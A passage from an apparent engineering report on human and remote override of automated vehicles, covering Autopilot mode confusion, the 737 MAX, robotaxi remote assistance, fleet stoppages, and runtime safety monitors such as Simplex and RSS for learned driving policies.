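Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about what the automation is doing. IoT World Today reports that in 111 of the Autopilot crashes, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer, the part that steers. According to NHTSA, Autopilot combines Autosteer with cruise control. A driver who feels the car holding its speed may therefore assume that it is still steering. NHTSA lists the change for mode confusion first among the five in Tesla's recall.

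Regulation 157 reduces this risk by preventing the system from automatically switching to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. The car may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency functions stay on. The car must show the change on its display and usually also make a sound.

Part of the regulation could still confuse drivers. If a driver brakes without holding the wheel, braking overrides the system's speed control, but the system stays active and issues a transition demand. For a moment, the driver controls the speed and the system controls the steering. Designers should test this state by asking drivers, just after they have braked, who is steering, and should treat a wrong answer as a design failure even if the car stayed in its lane.

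### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights the sensor was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

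The pilots had a physical override, a pair of switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, according to Indonesia's 2019 final accident report. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after using the switches, but the crew on the next flight never used them.

Before the second crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator had warned airlines about the fault and described the procedure. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the tail with the manual wheel, the only means left. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

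Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the NTSB found that the company's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted tail movement without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator.

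An available override can fail in use for different reasons. In Tempe, the brake pedal worked but the person was not watching. In the first 737 MAX crash, the pilots were attentive but did not know what they were counteracting, and in the second they used the cut-out but could not recover afterwards. Checking that the switch disconnects the motor would not have revealed any of these failures. Tests of a car's override need to use people who have not been told what will go wrong, reproduce all the alarms the fault would produce, and continue long enough after the override to show whether those people regain control.

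### What self-improvement adds

Drivers learn to supervise a car partly by learning how it usually behaves. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres a second always starts braking 60 metres before a stationary obstacle. If it passes that point without slowing, an experienced driver knows something is wrong. An emergency stop at 7 metres per second squared takes 16 metres, so the driver has about 2.9 seconds to respond.

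An update then teaches the car to start braking at 40 metres. It can still stop with a reasonable deceleration of 2.8 metres per second squared, and its safety score in simulation may not change. But a driver who waits for braking as the sign that the car has seen the obstacle now has only 1.6 seconds. A driver who still expects braking at 60 metres may intervene when nothing is wrong, find that the car was about to brake, and learn to wait longer.

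A developer should therefore list the car's behaviors that drivers rely on, such as where it starts braking and how long it hesitates before a turn. If an update changes one of these by more than a set amount, the developer should test it with people as well as in simulation, and tell drivers about the change in a sentence or two before their next trip. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to define the "regressions" it tracks between versions. That definition should include changes that make the car harder to supervise.

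Even an update that only removes errors can make supervision worse. Suppose one version needs the driver to prevent a crash once in 1,000 miles, and the driver misses one in 100 of those situations, which results in 10 crashes per million miles. The next version needs help only once in 10,000 miles. If the driver stays as attentive as before, the crash rate falls to one per million miles. But if the driver becomes less attentive and misses one situation in 10, the rate is still 10 per million miles.

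These figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would go from having to intervene 12 times a year to about once. In experiments, people took back control a second faster the second time, but that benefit may fade if a year passes between interventions. Eventually a system may fail so rarely that it hardly matters whether the driver is paying attention. Before then, there may be a long period when the system is good enough that people stop watching but they still have to intervene.

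### Choosing and testing the design

Most design choices involve a trade-off. A steering override that needs little force lets a weak or injured driver take control, but a knee against the wheel might also switch the system off.

| Choice | Problem if too low or too lax | Problem if too high or too strict | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | People respond late or drive badly afterwards | More unnecessary requests, which people learn to ignore | Unannounced requests to people reading, eating or resting; report the slowest 1% and everyone who never responds |
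| Steering force and duration | Accidental overrides | Failed or delayed overrides | Drivers of different strength correct a sudden drift; count accidental overrides in ordinary use |
| Driver monitoring | The car misses sleep or distraction | False alarms, which encourage people to defeat the monitor | Volunteers use phones, close their eyes and wear sunglasses; measure the delay before each warning |
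| Restricted conditions | The car enters places where nobody could take over in time | The system is less useful and hands over more often | Approach each boundary at full speed with an unresponsive driver; check that the car stops before it |

Each requirement can delay the override substantially. If a steering input has to last half a second, a car at motorway speed travels 15 metres before the override takes effect. The test should measure the time from the person's first movement until the car changes direction, to include this delay.

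Tests with a few dozen people can reveal an obviously bad design, but they cannot show that failures are rare. If nobody fails in n trials, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that fewer than one person in 1,000 fails to take over would require testing about 3,000 people once each, without a failure. That is around two-thirds of the number who took part in the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined. Testing each person more than once would require fewer people, but it would be less realistic because people respond faster the second time.

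The cars can supply some of the missing evidence. Regulation 157 requires them to record takeover requests, the type of override and the relevant software version, so a developer can compare versions. But the recorded times only have to be accurate to within one second, so the interval between two of them could be wrong by nearly two seconds. The average takeover takes only 2.7 seconds, so a developer needs more precise logs to tell whether an update has made people slower to take over.

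The most informative way to test an update is to recruit people who have driven the old version for several weeks, give half of them the new version, and expose both groups to the same unexpected failure on a track or in a simulator. If the drivers with the new version respond later or miss the failure more often, the developer should revise the update or restrict where it can drive, even if the new version makes fewer errors by itself.

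When these tests go badly, restricting conditions is often the best option because it does not require people to react faster than they can. If drivers cannot reliably catch an illegal pass within 3.3 seconds, the car should remain stopped at a school bus until the driver confirms that it may go. This works only if the car has a driver. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin on September 3, 2026. The vehicle has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

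## Design the override for a vehicle with no driver

A Cybercab has no pedals for a passenger to press, so people elsewhere hold most of the power to override it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff can do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice. Waymo, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro described similar limits, and only Tesla said its staff may drive a vehicle remotely. Waymo's staff do not watch the cars continuously. They respond when a car requests help, and a car does not request help when it misjudges a stopped school bus with high confidence.

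Nobody should rely on a remote override to prevent a mistake that takes four seconds. An override is more useful for problems that last longer, such as a car stuck in front of an ambulance or a fleet running a bad update.

### Who can intervene

| Who | What they can do | Can the car refuse or delay it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Ask to end the trip, call support, get out once the car has stopped | It may delay stopping | The car may have stopped among moving traffic |
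| Remote assistant | Answer a question or suggest a path | Yes | Usually acts only after a request |
| Remote driver | Move the car directly at low speed | At Tesla, the driving system must first grant access | Needs a good connection |
| Police or fire crew | Use hand signals, speak to the company, move the car by hand | Yes, until the company releases the controls | Takes the crew away from the emergency |
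| Fleet operator | Suspend trips, keep cars out of an area, tell them to park | Depends on the design | Cars in a traffic jam cannot leave |
| Regulator | Limit the fleet's size, area or speed, or suspend a permit | No, because the order binds the company | Usually takes days or weeks |

An assessor should confirm each row of the table by testing the vehicle on the road. For example, a remote assistant's console may have a "pull over" button, but the vehicle's software may be designed so that it can reject the instruction.

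### Advice, permission and commands

Companies have good reason to let the car reject a remote assistant's advice. The car's sensors show what is there now, while the assistant sees it after a slight delay. In one case Waymo describes, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it.

All seven companies said their systems would not act on dangerous advice, but this protection works only when the car recognises the danger. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the NTSB's finding that the Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

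Some requests for advice are in effect requests for permission. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve most questions themselves before anyone answers. But Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities commission, explains that a car that requests confirmation at a dark traffic light stays where it is until an assistant responds.

The safest arrangement is probably to require a stationary car to obey when people tell it to stay still, but let it refuse when they tell it to move. A moving car should have to obey an instruction to stop, but it should get a few seconds to choose where, because it may be on a railway crossing.

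Letting a car reject instructions can also leave it stuck. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith raises the possibility that a car might reject everything its remote assistants suggest. The developer should log every rejection and set a limit, perhaps two rejected paths or one minute, after which someone with more authority takes over or a crew goes to the car.

### Driving the car from elsewhere

As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff can take direct control of a car moving at 2 miles an hour or less, then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. According to Tesla's letter, this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a crew. Waymo has a narrower tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

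The low limits make sense because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote driver. Suppose the picture and the returning command together take half a second, and the driver takes one second to react. At 10 miles an hour, the car travels 6.7 metres before it begins to brake, compared with 1.3 metres at 2 miles an hour. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla did not provide its latency figure.

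Latency matters less for advice. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. A cyclist riding at 5 metres a second covers half a metre in the extra 100 milliseconds, but 50 metres while an assistant spends ten seconds working out what to do. Markey's office makes the stronger objection that overseas staff hold Philippine driving licences and may not know US traffic law. Waymo says it trains them on local rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States. An assessor could test the overseas staff's knowledge by showing them and the US staff the same school bus scenes and comparing their answers.

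Tesla's remote drivers also depend on the driving system, which has to grant them access. Its checks on the connection and the vehicle's health are sensible, but the fault that stranded the car might also prevent the system from granting access. Engineers should disable the learned policy on a test car and see whether a remote driver can still move it.

### When the connection fails

A driverless car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if an assistant never answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars move to or stay in a safe position and come to a controlled stop. Nuro promises only a "safe state", which could mean many things.

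Smith has argued for four years that SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Without one, a company could count a stop in a busy lane as a minimal risk condition. Smith suggests that if a system simply pauses in a lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4.

A minimum standard for a low-risk state could depend on how far away other drivers can see the stopped car. At 30 metres a second, an average driver needs about 145 metres to react and brake hard to a stop. A car that stops in the lane just beyond a bend, where drivers can see only 80 metres ahead, has not reached a low-risk state.

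To test the fallback, engineers can cut the connection at random points on a route and record where the car ends up. They should also cut it for every car in a district at once, because one car can usually find a free space at the kerb, but there may not be enough space for dozens on the same street. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

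### The Cruise crash

Pulling over can be dangerous. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over while she was beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise, which published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to clear the lane instead of staying still. A side camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

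A car that accelerates steadily from rest to 7.7 miles an hour covers 20 feet in about 3.5 seconds. In that time, a remote assistant would have had to receive an alert, work out that someone was under the car and send a command to stop. Only the car could realistically have prevented the dragging. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision.

After a collision that might have involved a person, the car should stay still until somebody has checked around and beneath it and given it permission to move, unless staying is clearly more dangerous. Waymo says its collision alerts should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that its cars pull over with or without staff confirmation. Waymo does not explain in its letter what a car checks before it moves, so an assessor should ask, and should test the answer with a dummy under the car.

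California regulators took much longer to intervene, suspending Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, which was 22 days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had relied on a video to show regulators the dragging instead of telling them about it, and that a poor internet connection had probably interfered with the video. A regulator that can suspend a fleet also needs its own access to the recordings.

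### Seventy assistants and a thousand requests

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles on February 17, 2026, or about one for every 43 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo had grown from six US cities to 15 by August, so the ratio may have changed. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, notes that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars at a public hearing in March.

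One person for 43 cars is plenty when requests are short and scattered. But suppose 1,000 cars send a request at the same moment, and each takes 30 seconds to answer:

requests answered per minute = 70 × 2 = 140

time to answer them all = 1,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 7.1 minutes

The average car waits more than three and a half minutes. California counts a stop of two minutes or more as a "stoppage event" if the car cannot proceed without outside help. The assistants would answer 280 requests in the first two minutes, so the other 720 cars could all count as stoppages. Answering all 1,000 requests within two minutes would take 250 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

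A cheaper solution is to have the cars wait at the kerb, where a seven-minute delay is only a nuisance. The same delay can bring a district to a standstill if cars are stopped in the middle of junctions. Operators can also put fewer cars on the road when staff are busy. Zoox monitors its remote staff's workload and says it will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or transfer requests to another centre.

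To plan staffing, an outsider would need to know how often cars request help, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes the engineering professor Missy Cummings, who thinks the companies withhold the number because it would show how limited their systems are. Waymo says the raw number is uninformative because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a fair objection to publishing the number alone, but Waymo could also publish how many requests left a car waiting and how long the slowest 1% took.

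A falling request rate also needs checking, because a car can learn to request help less often without driving better. Motional says human-reviewed paths can become training data that reduces the need for assistance. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. The drop suggests progress with obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

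### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant before going. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

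Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met California's two-minute definition. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Crews had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to SFCTA.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that firefighters sent to the substation had to move another. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times in about five hours, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, but the city had records of at least four and suspects there were more.

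A shortage of assistants alone may not explain the delays. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes them to a spike in requests, and adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If 7,000 crossings had all fallen within one hour and each had required an assistant, there would have been about 117 requests a minute. Seventy assistants taking 30 seconds per request could have answered 140 a minute.

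The simple calculation therefore doesn't explain the backlog. Waymo may have had fewer staff in December than in February, and those staff also served other cities. Only some are certified for a given type of request, and an answer during a blackout may take much longer than 30 seconds. If 15 assistants each took two minutes per request, capacity would drop to 7.5 requests a minute. Spread over 11 hours, 7,000 requests arrive at 10.6 a minute. At that rate, 186 would be waiting after an hour, and a new one would take about 25 minutes to reach an assistant.

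Smith suggests other possible causes, including failed wireless links and a poor system for prioritizing requests. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival could leave a line of cars stuck behind one that was still waiting for help. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

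Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. Sending fewer requests removes some of the human checks that caused the delay, and somebody should find out what mistakes those checks were preventing. If assistants answered "wait" to one request in 500, dropping 1,000 requests would allow about two bad crossings.

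### The Wuhan stoppage

The failure in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026 was more abrupt. At least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the city's roads, according to a traffic police officer quoted by GDN Online. TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me* reports that Baidu had more than 500 robotaxis in the city. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads without pulling over.

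The passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes online videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars. Being able to open the door is an adequate override for passengers only if the car has stopped where they can safely get out.

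Police suspected a system failure, and customer service staff mentioned network problems. EVMagz relays a Chinese news outlet's report, based on unnamed industry insiders, that the cars may have stopped as a built-in safety response. This is weak evidence, but if the report is right, each car may have followed its own safety rule while the fleet as a whole created a hazard.

More assistants would have helped little if the cars could not move or receive instructions. A robotaxi company should know which shared services, such as a map server or a login system, could stop all its cars if they failed, and should switch off each service in a test.

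China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after Baidu's outage, and the company's Wuhan service shut down during the investigation, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities later resumed issuing permits after a safety review.

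### What police and fire crews can do

Each step of getting a driverless car out of the way takes a San Francisco firefighter away from the fire. The firefighter first tries hand signals and, if those fail, speaks to the company through a microphone on the outside of the car. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

California adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on overrides:

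- Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits. Within two minutes, the company must direct its cars to leave and stay out.
- Remote drivers and assistants must meet standards for licensing and training.
- The department can limit a fleet's size, area, speed or operation in bad weather.

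The emergency provisions took effect on July 1 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). Since then, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

These are useful rules, and the 30-second limit addresses the 53-minute call. But a company could answer in 20 seconds and still take half an hour to move the car. The two-minute limit covers only sending the direction, which a car in a traffic jam cannot obey. Regulators should also measure the time from the first call or message until the road is clear.

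SFMTA wants companies to prepare emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test them in exercises with the city. Koopman goes further, arguing in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that a fleet could handle an earthquake. A good exercise would combine dark traffic signals, a failed phone network and a fire on one of the few open streets, because a real earthquake could cause all three at once.

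### Vehicles without a steering wheel

A firefighter cannot drive a Zoox robotaxi out of the way because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox's remote staff cannot drive it either. They can suggest a path, but if the driving system cannot follow it, somebody has to move the vehicle another way. For vehicles like this, low-speed remote driving may be worth its risks. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* treats a remote driver's help with a vehicle that has no manual controls as equivalent to a person getting in and driving.

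Crews could also carry a plug-in controller. An assessor should time a crew moving the vehicle ten metres with the main computer switched off, and again with no power. If the wheels lock when power fails, the crew needs a way to release them or equipment to lift the vehicle.

US law affects how much control the regulator has over such designs. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, some of which assume that a person is driving. A vehicle that does not meet them needs an exemption. Zoox originally certified its own vehicle, and NHTSA investigated whether it complied. In August 2025, NHTSA closed the investigation and granted an exemption for demonstrations. According to Zoox's letter, the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

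NHTSA has also taken up the certification of Tesla's Cybercab. The outcome matters beyond the steering wheel because NHTSA can set conditions on remote staff and reporting when it grants an exemption, but a manufacturer that validly certifies its own vehicle doesn't need an exemption and so avoids those conditions. Congress or NHTSA could close this gap by setting the same requirements for every driverless vehicle. Senator Edward J. Markey plans a bill that would set federal standards for remote staff and latency, according to his office.

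### Stopping a whole fleet

A fleet-wide stop protects against a fault that every car shares, such as a bad update or an intruder in the control system, but it also creates hazards. When Waymo suspended its service in San Francisco, cancelling trips did not clear the cars from the streets, and most reports of trouble with driverless cars came after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m.

Stopping every car immediately can cause more crashes than giving the cars time to park properly. Suppose a faulty update causes one serious crash per 100,000 miles. Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026, or nearly 4,000 miles every ten minutes, so if the cars take ten minutes to park, the expected number of serious crashes is 0.04. Suppose also that stopping 3,000 cars immediately, wherever they are, gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious crash, for an expected 0.3 crashes.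 Both risks are invented, but if the risk from stopping is held fixed, the immediate stop is better only if the fault causes a serious crash more than about once every 13,000 miles.

Operators therefore need several versions of the command:

1. Accept no new trips.
2. Finish or shorten current trips, then park out of traffic.
3. Pull over at the nearest suitable place.
4. Stop at once.

The last should normally apply to one car or a small area. The operator should also be able to select cars by software version, so that a fault in one version does not take every car off the road.

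Anyone who can send these commands can disrupt a city. Aurora points out that nobody can remotely steer a truck that has no remote steering. That is a security advantage, but a stop command still needs protection. May Mobility's system blocks expired and unauthorised commands, so an intruder cannot record an old one and send it again. A fleet-wide stop should require approval from two people with separate hardware keys. Restarting the fleet needs at least as much protection, because it sets thousands of stationary cars moving.

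A stop command cannot reach a car that has lost its connection. One answer is to give each car permission to operate that expires unless renewed. If the permission lasts ten minutes and the car stops when it expires, a server failure could stop the whole fleet. A two-hour permission, after which the car finishes its trip and parks, would avoid this, but a faulty version could run for more than two hours on a car out of contact.

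The operator should rehearse the stop with a few dozen cars at a quiet hour, then at rush hour, and count the blocked lanes and the cars that need retrieving. In San Francisco, roughly 4% of stops required retrieval. At that rate, stopping 3,000 cars would leave 120 to collect, and 20 crews taking 40 minutes per car would need four hours.

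## Put a limit on the learned driver that it cannot change

Stopping a fleet takes minutes and a remote assistant needs several seconds to respond, so only an onboard system can catch a mistake that unfolds in four seconds. A runtime monitor can do this without anyone understanding the learned policy. It needs the policy's proposed action, an estimate of what is around the car, and a safe action to substitute.

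Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety argument for the monitor does not depend on how the driver works, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time a learning loop produces a new driver. They add that developers still need some confidence in the driver itself.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a common form of runtime assurance. A complex primary controller, here the learned driver, proposes commands. A simpler backup controller always has a safe response ready, such as braking in the lane. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is approaching a safety boundary, and decision logic selects which controller's command reaches the brakes and steering.

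The monitor cannot just check whether the car is safe at this moment. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor has to check whether the backup would still work after the proposed command. It might do this ten times a second:

1. The learned driver proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the car would be after following that command for a tenth of a second.
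3. From there, it simulates the backup until the car reaches a state that engineers have shown to be safe, such as standing still in a suitable place.
4. If the whole simulated path respects the limits, the command goes through.
5. If not, the decision logic sends the backup's command instead.

The car follows the learned driver's command only if the system predicts that the backup would still work afterward. Otherwise, the backup takes over from the current position, where it still works. A car that starts safe therefore stays safe, provided the predictions are right. Engineers can save computing time on the road by calculating the safe region in advance, but this is difficult for complicated systems and often produces a region smaller than necessary.

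### When to switch, and when to switch back

In the school bus example, the result depends on which rule people give the monitor. With the same distance, acceleration and braking as before, a monitor whose only rule is to stop before the bus lets the car accelerate for 3.2 seconds, to about 14 miles an hour. It then brakes hard and stops the car about 0.7 metres short of the bus. The monitor has worked as designed, but a child could have stepped out during those seconds. A better rule is that a car that has stopped for a school bus may not move until the stop arm folds back, so the monitor blocks the first command to move.

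The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned driver. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the driver's commands are safe again. If the driver still commands the car to go, the car may switch repeatedly between the two controllers, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. This can wear out parts and jolt passengers. A latched monitor keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. At the bus, the condition could be that the lights have been off and the arm folded for two seconds. After a more serious intervention, a person might have to reset the system.

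Another design, the active set invariance filter, makes the smallest correction that keeps the car safe. If the driver requests an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and the highest safe value is −1, the filter sends −1 instead of braking fully. This makes the ride smoother but takes more computing. A long series of small corrections is also easy to miss, so the car should log the size of each one.

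### How far behind is far enough?

A monitor needs limits that people can state precisely. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, since no car can guarantee that it will never be in one when surrounding traffic can leave it no way to escape. Its first rule is that the car must not hit another vehicle from behind.

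Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating at rate a during that time. It then brakes at rate b or harder. Let its initial speed be v, the front car's speed be w, and the front car's hardest braking be B. The distances are:

- rear car, while responding: vρ + ½aρ²
- rear car, while braking: (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b
- front car, while braking: w² ÷ 2B

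The safe gap is what the rear car needs minus what the front car covers, or zero if that is negative:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B

Comparing where the cars stop is enough, because the front car brakes harder, so once their speeds are equal, the gap only shrinks until both have stopped.

If both cars travel at 20 metres a second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3, own braking of 4 and front-car braking of 8 metres per second squared, then d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

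| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 63 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 35 m |
| Own braking is at least 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Own braking is only 3 m/s², perhaps on a wet road | 62 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68 m |

If the gap becomes too small, the car may take up to ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at rate b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is already stationary, it must stay stopped. With several vehicles nearby, the monitor calculates the highest acceleration each one allows and applies the lowest of these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately left out any duty to speed up for a tailgater, which could conflict with the duty to brake.

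Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would slow traffic considerably, though it sounds like the safest choice. With cars five metres long, a lane moving at 20 metres a second carries about 1,500 cars an hour with 43-metre gaps and fewer than 1,000 with 68-metre gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. At the very least, the learning loop must not be able to edit them, because raising the car's own assumed braking from 4 to 6 metres per second squared would cut the gap by almost half without changing the learned driver.

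### What a proof leaves out

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS rules, proving separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. These proofs are much stronger evidence than many successful test drives, because they cover every case that fits the assumptions.

The proof cannot establish that the car's measurements are right. If the front car is travelling at 15 metres a second but the sensors report 20, the safe gap is 54 metres and the monitor accepts 43. If perception misses the front car completely, the monitor has no measurements of it to put in the formula.

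Distance rules also do not cover the school bus, because the oncoming car can stay in its own lane and pass the bus without coming dangerously close to anyone. RSS has a rule for places with limited visibility, which might slow the car, but no rule that requires it to stop for a stop arm. The monitor needs a separate rule for that and a reliable way to detect the arm.

### Waymo's validation layer

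A layer checks the Waymo Driver's paths against hard physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo says this layer is independent and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The company considers it essential for driverless service at scale.

However, the AI in the layer draws on reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This may help it judge situations that are difficult to reduce to a formula, but then it is unclear in what sense the layer's limits are "hard". Engineers can check a stopping-distance rule by hand, but a learned judgement about whether a path is legal needs much the same inspection as the Driver.

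It is also unclear how independent the layer's perception is from the Driver's. In Waymo's account of its foundation model, one decoder generates both the car's paths and signals for validating them. The model's structured outputs, such as objects and road layout, also support safety checks while the car drives. If the layer relies on these outputs and the shared encoder misses a stop arm, the Driver could propose an illegal pass and the layer could approve it. Neither post describes separate perception for the layer or reports how many bad paths the layer catches.

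The pass in Austin is a good first case to examine because Waymo had already described the layer by then. The layer may have had no rule for stop arms, failed to detect this one, or let the remote assistant's incorrect answer override its own detection. Its log from those few seconds should show what happened.

Backup hardware does not solve this problem. Fox News reports that Waymo's cars have backup computing, braking, steering and power. These backups protect against a broken part, but a second computer running the same software would probably allow the same pass.

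### What independence requires

Independence can make a demanding safety target testable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one fatality per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that directly would take around 30 billion miles of driving, and developers would have to start again if they changed the planning software.

Suppose instead that two perception systems each miss a danger in one hour out of 32,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to validate such a design. But if one system shares 1% of the other's misses, both fail together about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times as often, so a developer has to measure how many misses the systems share.

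Separate sensors are the most obvious requirement. According to I-Connect007's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite*, Mobileye uses one perception system based on cameras and another based on radar and lidar, each able to build a full model of the surroundings. This arrangement is strong for detecting obstacles but helps less at a school bus, because only a camera can show whether the lamps are flashing red. For that rule, the monitor may need its own camera and a different network.

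The monitor's learned parts also need different training data from the driver's, or they may share its blind spots, much as Vista and GEM shared one for crashes. The monitor and the driver should not be built on the same foundation model or trained by the same critic.

Finally, people who are not responsible for the learned driver need to approve changes to the monitor. Suppose a new driver performs well in simulation, but the monitor blocks many of its plans. The easiest way to meet a release date is to relax the monitor, and a manager responsible for both the driver and the monitor may see that as routine tuning.

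### NVIDIA, Mobileye and BMW

NVIDIA relies more openly on written rules. Its end-to-end model and modular system both send their output to safety guardrails, which NVIDIA describes as deterministic, rule-based functions. The guardrails release either the validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. A hypervisor, software that keeps programs on the same computer apart, stops failures elsewhere from reaching the vehicle's controls. The Mercedes-Benz CLA has a related design, in which an end-to-end system does the core driving while a classical NVIDIA safety system runs in parallel.

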